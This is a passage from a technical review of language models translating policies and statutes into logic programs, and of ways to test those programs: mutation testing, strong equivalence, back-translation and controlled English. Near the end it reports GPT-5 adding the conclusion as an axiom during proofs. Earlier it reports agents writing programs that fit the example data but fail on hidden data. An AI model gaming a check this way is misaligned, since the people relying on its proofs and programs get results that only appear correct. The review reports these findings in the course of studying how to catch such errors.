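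Ishay and Lee don't explain the drop. One guess is that a model shifts towards the more cautious reading when it checks its work. In the version of the file program with a default about recent files, one answer set permits deleting a and the other prohibits it, so the credulous answer to "may the agent delete a?" is yes. A model given these conflicting answer sets might treat the permission as doubtful and revise the program to require agreement. This would raise skeptical scores and lower credulous ones, which is roughly the pattern in the results. If the prompt named no definition, the two frontier models in NAF-Bench also gave a definite answer only when all answer sets agreed. But nobody has examined the revisions to test this guess.

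### Feedback that includes the right answer

The loop could work better if the feedback included the expected output. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DatalogBench* with much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Datalog is a simpler relative of ASP. The dialect they used, Soufflé, forbids recursion through default negation, so every program has exactly one result.

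The benchmark has 136 tasks, mostly from program analysis, graph problems and formal reasoning, and 34 of the reference programs use negation. A model receives a question in English and the names and types of the input and output relations, and has to invent any other predicates it needs. Li and colleagues then run the program on hidden data and count it as correct only if the output matches exactly.

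When models wrote a program in a single attempt, the best result was 75.7%. Most failures were compile errors, typically because a model had invented a helper predicate and then failed to declare it or give it consistent types. In the file program, `ab` would be such a helper predicate. Soufflé rejects any program that uses an undeclared relation, such as one that tests `held` but declares only `legal_hold`. Clingo runs the corresponding ASP program and at most prints a message. Declarations would therefore make it easy to catch some naming errors that are silent in ASP.

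Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. After each attempt, the agent received either the compile error or a sample of the rows where its output differed from the correct output on example data. The agents solved up to 86.8% of the tasks. Compile errors almost disappeared, and most remaining failures were programs that ran but produced incorrect output, especially in tasks that need recursion.

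So the pattern from 2025 also holds for mid-2026 models, even when the feedback contains correct results. The agents no longer had to judge their own output, but they could learn only from the example data. Both agents wrote some programs that matched the example exactly but failed on the hidden data.

To check how many errors a single data set can miss, Li and colleagues slightly altered the benchmark's correct programs by deleting a rule, deleting a condition or changing a variable. Of the 1,521 altered programs that compiled, the first hidden data set for each task exposed 1,246, and the full collection exposed 1,440. So 194 wrong programs gave the right output on the first data set but failed on another. Leaving `not ab(F)` out of rule 1 is the same kind of change as deleting a condition, and it goes unnoticed if the records contain only a and b.

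### Statutes translated into Prolog

Puzzles and graph problems have plainly stated rules. Statutes are closer to the policies an agent would have to follow, and most experiments that translate statutes use Prolog. Standard Prolog has negation as failure but no strong negation, so a model can't confuse the two, though it can still leave out an exception or write one that never applies.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes SARA as the most widely used dataset in tax law. It contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 cases. Its creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated every section and case into Prolog by hand. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, uses SARA to test models that work with a Prolog solver. The hand-written translation describes events with a fixed list of 61 predicates.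 A shared list like this prevents the mismatched names that Horner and colleagues found, if the model keeps to it.

If experts have already encoded the statute, a model only has to supply the facts of a case. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models had to write both the rules and the facts in Prolog for each case. The benchmark's 6,232 tasks combine SARA with cases on airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The newest models tested date from late 2025. The published scores understate performance on ordinary cases because they are for subsets that Dou and colleagues selected for difficulty.

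On the hard tax calculations, no model got more than 44.4% right. Worked examples in the prompt raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% and GPT-5.2's from 2.5% to 77.9%, but worked examples lowered both models' scores on the tax calculations. On yes-or-no questions about tax, several models did better without Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a macro-F1 score, which gives both answers equal weight, of 70 out of 100 when it answered directly and 44 when it wrote a program without worked examples in the prompt. Each subset has only 28 to 80 cases, so many of the scores could be off by 15 points or more.

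The models wrote each program in one attempt, without seeing any solver output. Programs that didn't run were more common than unusable direct answers, but a large share of the errors came from Prolog programs that ran and gave a wrong result.

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in cases where o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every time. These are the percentages when the prompt contained no examples:

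| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amounts | 35 | 52 | 13 | – |
| Tax, yes or no | 47 | 42 | 12 | – |
| Baggage fees | 12 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
| Housing law | 93.5 | – | – | 6.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3 | – | – | 22.7 |

"Wrong rule" means that the model applied the wrong statute, subsection or fee schedule. Dou and colleagues also mention misread eligibility criteria under this label, so it probably covers mistranslated exceptions. Because exceptions and negation have no separate category, the high figures for housing law may include many missing exceptions or hardly any.

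The method relies on comparing each faulty program with a reference program, but the reference may itself lack an exception. A model wrote the references, and Dou and colleagues kept each one that ran and gave the known answer to its case. They checked only a sample by hand. A program with a missing exception can still give the right answer if the exception doesn't affect that case. For example, a reference for the file program that lacked rule 4 would pass if its case concerned file a.

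### Training models to write ASP

Researchers have also tried to improve the programs by training the models. Ishay and colleagues' 2023 puzzle prompts for GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave the models no way to correct a faulty program. LLASP, a model with about two billion parameters fine-tuned on basic ASP patterns, appeared a year later and wrote correct programs more often than much larger models of the time. *Fine-tuning LLMs for answer set programming* (Coppolillo, Calimeri and colleagues, 2026) extends LLASP to more complex problems and reports that it still beats most general-purpose models tested, above all at writing programs that are correct and not merely valid.

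*A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses the solver to help create training examples and to supply a reward that guides the model as it writes. The method builds a puzzle program piece by piece. After each new constraint, it checks for syntax errors and whether the constraint has reduced the number of possible solutions.

That check suits puzzles because each clue should rule something out, but it wouldn't help with defaults. The file program has exactly one answer set with or without rule 4, so counting answer sets doesn't show whether the exception for shared files is there. A reward for rules that eliminate answer sets might lead a model to write defaults as constraints. This is speculation, as the study deals only with puzzles.

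In *BLAST*, Borroto Santana, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first benchmark dedicated to writing ASP code. It tests eight models on ten well-known graph problems and introduces two measures of whether a program has the intended meaning. Problems such as graph colouring need choice rules and constraints, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how models encode exceptions.

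### What the totals can show about the four errors

None of these studies counts the four errors separately, and one kind of error can fall into several of their categories. In the classification that Ishay and Lee use for puzzles, most versions of the file program that lack `ab` or use the wrong negation would count as having wrong answer sets. But a version that drops the minus sign from `not -permitted(F)` in rule 1, which is also a negation error, would count as having no answer set, as would one that writes the default as a constraint. Each category also includes mistakes that have nothing to do with exceptions.

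Some faulty programs would count as correct. Without `not ab(F)`, the file program gives the right verdict on files a and b but the wrong one on c and d. A benchmark that tests one of the four files, chosen at random, would miss the error half the time. If the model writes the hold as a constraint, the program still doesn't permit the agent to delete b, so a question about permission gets the right answer even though the prohibition is gone.

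The scores on default problems set an upper limit on how often such errors changed an answer. With revision and the compact guide, the five models got an average of 9.5% of the skeptical questions and 19% of the credulous ones wrong from all causes, so the four errors together can't have caused more wrong answers than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every skeptical question correctly, so the errors changed none of its answers on those 200 problems. These limits apply to 2025 models and to problems that state their defaults openly, whereas a policy may leave the reader to work out that a rule has exceptions.

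The closest published evidence on missing exceptions is a count of missing constraints. In one set of 100 difficult grid puzzles, the four reasoning models left out part of the description in 46 programs with no guide, 66 with the long guide and 32 with the compact one. Ishay and Lee blame the length of the prompt, because the guide's content has no bearing on which clues a model encodes. A long policy might cause omissions in the same way. A missing clue often leaves a puzzle with extra solutions, which a model can detect, but a policy program that lacks an exception usually still has a single answer set.

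## Checks that reveal a changed permission

Solver feedback rarely exposes an error that doesn't stop a policy program from running, but a test with a known answer can. The four files in the file program already form a small test suite. File a is a normal case, b is a strong exception, c is a weak exception, and d is a case with missing information. Each test supplies the facts about one file, runs the program, and compares its verdict with the verdict the policy requires.

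The table applies these tests to 23 alterations from the earlier sections. The records contain only one file at a time, so a contradiction about one file can't remove the verdicts on the others. A dash means the verdict is still correct.

| Program | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original program | permitted | prohibited | no verdict | no verdict |
| rule 3 tests `held(F)` | – | – | – | permitted |
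| rule 3 tests `not held(F)` | no verdict | – | – | – |
| rule 3 tests `-held(F)` | no verdict | – | – | permitted |
| rule 2 tests `not -held(F)` | – | – | – | prohibited |
| rule 1 tests `-ab(F)` | no verdict | – | – | – |
| rule 1 tests `not permitted(F)` | no answer set | – | – | – |
| closing rule for `-permitted` | two answer sets | – | prohibited | prohibited |
| closing rule for `-held` | – | – | – | permitted |
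| closing rule for `held` | – | – | – | prohibited |
| rule 1 without `not ab(F)` | – | – | permitted | permitted |
| rule 1 with only `temp(F)` | – | no answer set | permitted | permitted |
| the same, without rule 2 | – | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| hold written as a constraint | – | no verdict | – | – |
| the same, without rule 3 | – | no answer set | – | permitted |
| `:- temp(F), not permitted(F).` instead of rule 1 | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set |
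| the same constraint added to rule 1 | – | no answer set | no answer set | no answer set |
| the same constraint with a choice rule instead of rule 1 | – | no answer set | permitted | permitted |
| the choice rule alone instead of rule 1 | two answer sets | – | two answer sets | two answer sets |
| records say `legal_hold(b)` or `held(file_b)` | – | no verdict | – | – |
| records say `legal_hold` throughout | no verdict | no verdict | – | – |
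| rule 4 concludes `abnormal(F)` | – | – | permitted | – |
| rule 2 also requires `-released(F)` | – | no verdict | – | – |
| records say `legal_hold(b)` and rule 3 tests `held(F)` | – | permitted | – | permitted |

All four files are necessary, because each exposes at least one error that the other three do not. File d exposes the most, 15 of the 23, including the tempting mistake of leaving both negations out of rule 3. Testers are probably also most likely to forget this case, since people think of files that are on hold or shared before they think of gaps in the records.

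A test that checks only whether the agent may delete a file misses five of these errors, because the agent has no permission before or after the change. In three of them, file b goes from prohibited to no verdict, and in the other two, file d goes from no verdict to prohibited. To catch these errors, a test must check for both `permitted(F)` and `-permitted(F)`.

A test also has to count answer sets. If a model keeps rule 1 and adds the constraint, the program has no answer set for b, c or d, so a test that only checks that `permitted(b)` is absent from the output will pass. With the closing rule for `-permitted`, file a has two answer sets, and a test that reads only the first may pass by chance. Running clingo with the argument `0` lists all answer sets.

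Four cases still don't cover everything. Suppose that a model adds a condition to rule 2 (a constructed alteration):

```
-permitted(F) :- temp(F), held(F), not shared(F).   % 2, with an extra condition
```

All four tests pass, but a file that is both on hold and shared goes from prohibited to no verdict. A temporary file can be on hold, not on hold or of unknown status, and it can be shared or not, which makes six combinations, few enough to test them all easily. A policy with ten facts that can each be true, false or unknown has 59,049 combinations, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

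### Mutation testing

Li and colleagues used mutation testing, which measures how good a set of tests is. They deleted rules and conditions from correct Datalog programs and checked whether their data exposed the change. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test catches it if the mutant's output differs from the original's. If many mutants go undetected, the tests need more cases.

Janhunen, Niemelä and colleagues, in *Random vs. Structure-Based Testing of Answer-Set Programs*, used mutants to compare two ways of choosing tests for ASP. They took programs for four problems from an ASP competition, replaced the variables with constants, and changed the programs in five ways:

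- deleting a condition
- deleting a rule
- adding or removing a `not`
- replacing one atom with another from the program
- raising or lowering a numerical bound by one

Janhunen and colleagues generated 100 mutants of each program for every kind of change it allowed. They removed any that behaved exactly like the original, since no test can catch those.

One set of tests consisted of 1,000 random inputs. The other followed the program's structure, using coverage measures that the same group had introduced in *On Testing Answer-Set Programs*. To cover a rule, the tests must include an input for which its body holds and one for which it doesn't. To cover a constraint, they must include an input that would violate it.

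On a program that generates mazes, the random inputs caught 9% of the mutants, while about 261 structure-based inputs caught 89%. For mutants with an added or removed `not`, the figures were 16% and 94%. On a program that looks for a path through a graph, random inputs caught 61% and structure-based inputs 52%, though there were more random inputs. Both methods caught every mutant on the other two problems. Janhunen and colleagues explain that a typical input for one of them, the game Solitaire, has tens of thousands of answer sets, any of which can reveal the fault. A policy program like the file program has one answer set per case, so each test reveals much less and the choice of cases matters more.

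Rule coverage alone would be too weak a test for the file program. Files a, b and c cover all four rules, because rule 3 applies to b and not to a. But four of the errors in the table show up only when d is tested too.

Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, defined 20 kinds of change for programs with variables. Several closely match the four errors that this reference covers. The examples are theirs:

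| Error | Change | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| confused negations | remove strong negation | `norm(X) :- -mutant(X).` | `norm(X) :- mutant(X).` |
| missing abnormality predicate | delete a condition | `norm(X) :- p(X), not ab(X).` | `norm(X) :- p(X).` |
| default as a constraint | delete the head | `norm(X) :- p(X), not ab(X).` | `:- p(X), not ab(X).` |
| exception that never fires | rename a predicate | `:- e(a,b).` | `:- r(a,b).` |

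In one study, researchers examined how large test inputs have to be. They generated up to 300 mutants of each of 20 competition programs and tested them on every permissible input up to a given number of different constants. On the path problem, inputs with one constant caught 25% of the mutants, two caught 96% and three caught all of them. For graph colouring, the rate rose from 22% with two constants to 95% with four. Most of the mutants that were never caught appeared to behave like the original program, usually because the changed part was redundant.

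Oetsch and colleagues suggest a starting test size equal to the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of variables in any rule. The file program has no constants and one variable per rule, so tests with one or two files are a reasonable start. This is only a rule of thumb. They also prove that, even for programs without negation, no general method can decide whether passing all tests up to a given size guarantees a correct program.

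These changes to the file program show why a test suite needs d. Deleting rule 1 changes only the verdict on a, deleting rule 2 only the one on b, deleting rule 4 only the one on c, and deleting rule 3 only the one on d. Single changes to the negations in rule 3 would not have shown the need for d, because testing a detects the removal of either `not` or the minus sign, and fails only when both are removed. Oetsch and colleagues make one change at a time, relying on the observation that tests which catch simple errors often catch combinations too. That works here because the tester must include d to detect the deletion of rule 3.

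Deleting single conditions is less informative. Rules 1 to 4 have nine conditions in total. Removing `temp(F)` from rule 1 or rule 3 makes the rule unsafe, so clingo rejects it. The four files expose four of the remaining seven mutants and miss these three:

| Deleted condition | What would expose the change |
|---|---|
| `temp(F)` in rule 2 | a file on hold that is not temporary |
| `temp(F)` in rule 4 | nothing, because only rule 1 uses `ab(F)` and it tests `temp(F)` itself |
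| `not -permitted(F)` in rule 1 | a prohibition from another source |

Mutation testing can also find errors without a list of correct verdicts. If deleting a rule changes no output for any small input, the rule is probably redundant, and Oetsch and colleagues regard redundancy as a common sign of a mistake. Deleting any rule from the correct file program changes some output. But if rule 3 tests `held(F)`, deleting it changes nothing, because rule 2 already blocks the permission for every file on hold. Rules 3 and 4 are both redundant when rule 1 lacks `not ab(F)`, and rule 4 is redundant when it concludes `abnormal(F)`. A hold written as a constraint is also redundant. The check misses the version in which rule 3 tests `-held(F)`, because each rule still affects some verdict. It also can't detect an exception that the model left out.

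### Strong equivalence

The last row of the small table describes two programs that give the same verdicts on all records but differ once someone adds a prohibition. *Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) introduced a stricter comparison that covers such additions. Programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if P ∪ R and Q ∪ R have the same answer sets for every set of rules R, which can include facts and exceptions.

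These two versions of rule 3 fail the test:

```
ab(F) :- temp(F), not -held(F).
ab(F) :- temp(F), held(F).
```

With no facts added, there are no files, so both programs have the empty set as their only answer set and are equivalent in the ordinary sense. If we add `temp(d)` to both, only the first derives `ab(d)`. Comparing two policy programs without any facts therefore shows very little.

Nobody can try every possible R, but two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same models in the logic of here-and-there, so comparing those models is enough. A candidate model is a pair of sets of atoms (H, T), where every atom in H is also in T. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (Heuer, 2023) defines an atom as true if it is in H, and `not p` as true if p is not in T. The pair satisfies a rule if the head is true whenever the body is,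 both for (H, T) and for (T, T).

If the file program has only file a in its records, and H and T are both {temp(a), -held(a), -permitted(a)}, the original rule 1 is satisfied because `not -permitted(a)` is false. Without that condition, the rule's body is true but `permitted(a)` is missing, so the shortened rule is violated and the two programs aren't strongly equivalent. The pair also suggests a fact, `-permitted(a)`, that separates the programs when added to both. Theorem provers can automate such checks, for example to decide whether a modified program can safely replace the original.

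The same comparison distinguishes the file program from the direct version that lists every exception in the default, because the two differ once someone adds an exception through `ab`.

Strong equivalence can be too strict a test for a policy. Removing `temp(F)` from rule 4 never changes a verdict on its own, but it makes shared files abnormal even if they aren't temporary, so the answer sets can differ. A program that uses `legal_hold` consistently in its rules and records would also fail a comparison with one that uses `held` because the names differ, although both encode the same policy.

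The main obstacle is that the comparison needs a trusted reference program, and anyone who already has one doesn't need a model to write it. The method is more useful after the first translation, when a model tidies up or repairs a program that someone has checked. Another option is to compare two independent translations. If they differ, at least one should be checked, but both may contain the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

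### Fixed forms and back-translation

Another approach is to limit what the model can write. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have a model fill in a form for each sentence of a policy. The form records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A grammar restricts the model's output to this form, and ordinary code turns the form into a policy for NGAC, a US access-control standard. Every rule stays linked to the sentence it came from.

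NGAC treats exceptions more simply than ASP does. A prohibition always overrides a permission, much like a strong exception. A weak exception has to become a condition on the permission, so the translation must preserve conditions.

Habib and colleagues tested the system on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for health records, course registration and conference management. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on their own server. Adding the grammar raised the share of outputs that compiled from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the reference annotation barely changed, going from 44.1% to 44.5%.

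Exact matches understate the quality of the outputs, because there are often several ways to write the same rule. Habib and colleagues therefore also compared each output with its source sentence, without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful, counting those with only minor problems, compared with 90.2% for their earlier system, which used several commercial models.

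To find the remaining errors, the system translates each rule back into an English sentence with a fixed template. A separate model call, called the judge, then decides whether the original sentence states that rule. Five simple checks that don't use a model look for suspicious patterns, such as a sentence with "may" or "must" whose form contains no permission or duty. People review whatever these checks flag.

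The combined check flagged 75 sentences (10.5%), of which 25 were entirely correct and 24 had only minor problems. It found 26 of the 31 real errors. The breakdown below is derived from their description:

| Real error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| permission or duty recorded only as "X is part of Y" | 18 | 17 |
| wrong trigger for a duty | 7 | 7 |
| lost condition | 4 | 1 |
| wrong object | 1 | 0 |
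| empty sentence | 1 | 1 |

Lost conditions are the closest counterpart to a missing exception, and the check missed three out of four. The sample is tiny, but a plausible reason is that a rule missing a condition still matches part of the policy. For example, a policy may let students register until registration closes, while the rule lets them register with no deadline. The judge is also shown only the rules that exist, so if the model left out an exception that should have been its own rule, there may be nothing to translate back.

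The judge did better in a larger test with deliberately inserted errors, finding 94.6% of 650 errors, including every case in which a permission had become a prohibition or the reverse. It also flagged 2.3% of the correct permissions. But none of the six kinds of inserted error removed a condition, so this score doesn't show how well the method detects missing exceptions.

Conditions can also disappear after the translation. The Policy Machine, the program that enforces NGAC policies, can't check the conditions recorded in the form, so the standard export always grants conditional permissions. This was too broad for 98 of 715 permissions. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that omits these permissions and leaves the application to check their conditions.

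A form for ASP could ask directly about the choices that models tend to get wrong. This constructed example covers the exceptions in the file program:

| Exception | Effect | If the records don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| on hold | forbids deletion | treat the file as an exception |
| shared | cancels the permission | treat the file as normal |

Ordinary code could generate rules 2 and 3 from the "on hold" row and rule 4 from the "shared" row, and always include both `not` conditions in rule 1. A model could then no longer omit or misspell `not ab(F)`, but it could still omit a row or choose the wrong entry in the last column. If it entered "treat the file as normal" for holds, the code would produce the version that permits d.

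The back-translation should describe a case as well as the rule. A statement of the rule, such as "Files on hold are exempt from the permission", sounds right even for the faulty version. The policy's owner can spot and reject the error in a specific case, such as "The agent may delete a file if nobody knows whether it is on hold".

### Controlled English

Controlled English replaces the form with a restricted set of sentences, each with one fixed translation. PENG, the system Gao describes, translates a sentence containing "normally", "generally" or "typically" as a default and a sentence beginning with "Exclude that" as a constraint. A policy writer has to choose between the two in English, where a colleague who doesn't know ASP can see the choice.

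These constructed sentences follow PENG's patterns and correspond to the four rules of the file program:

| Rule | Controlled English |
|---|---|
| 1 | Temporary files are normally deletable. |
| 2 | If a temporary file is held then the file is not deletable. |
| 3 | If there is no evidence that a temporary file is not held then the file is abnormally deletable. |
| 4 | If a temporary file is shared then the file is abnormally deletable. |

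A reader could easily take "abnormally deletable" to mean that the agent may delete the file under unusual circumstances. Gao proposes a different notation for such cases, in which every sentence allows exceptions unless the writer labels it "strict", and each exception names the sentence it modifies. If the writer forgets the label, the sentence allows exceptions, which is usually right for a general permission but could weaken a prohibition meant to be absolute.

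PENG's editor shows which words can come next, so people don't have to learn the grammar first, and it displays a paraphrase of what they have written. PENG also recognises synonyms from a fixed list, such as "fog" and "mist". An entry for "hold" and "legal hold" would prevent the mismatch in names, but someone would have to think of adding it.

One can also translate the program back into English. *Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language* (2018) presents a single grammar that translates controlled English into an ASP program and back. The round trip preserves the meaning but not necessarily the wording. Someone can therefore change the program and read the result in English without relying on a second model's interpretation. The grammar can't be used to check whether the original policy meant the same thing, so a person still has to compare the policy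 with the English output.

A language model could rewrite an ordinary policy in controlled English and use such a grammar to translate the result. The model would still have to decide whether "not under hold" means "not held" or "there is no evidence that the file is held", and the grammar would translate either choice correctly.

### When the program and its tests share a misreading

Suppose a model treats a missing hold record as no hold. It writes rule 3 with `held(F)` and, when asked for test cases, lists d as permitted. The program passes every test. Mutation testing can confirm that the tests detect small changes, but not that their expected verdicts are right. A second translation by the same model may well be strongly equivalent to the first, and the same model may approve the back-translation when used as a judge.

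Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, to see whether the two judges would miss the same errors. The new judge found 24 of the 31 errors, and the original found 26. Both missed the same four, so adding the second judge caught only one more error.

A wrong policy can still get a perfect score on an enforcement test. When Habib and colleagues tested enforcement, the Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 access requests, even with the export that ignored conditions. The expected answers came from the compiled policy, not from the original sentences, so the test could confirm only that the machine enforced what the policy contained. They acknowledge this limit.

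Kim and colleagues similarly found that a comparison reveals some errors and misses others. They had models translate premises into Lean, then separately prove a conclusion from that fixed translation. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an axiom during the proof, often the conclusion itself. Comparing the two steps revealed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one problem, it translated a statement about winning at a certain place as one about winning at a certain event, which was the conclusion it had to prove. The comparison didn't reveal this error because the proof was valid and both steps used the same translation.

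For the file program, someone who knows what the policy is for has to supply the expected verdict on d. That person doesn't need to read ASP to answer "May the agent delete a file if nobody knows whether it is on hold?"
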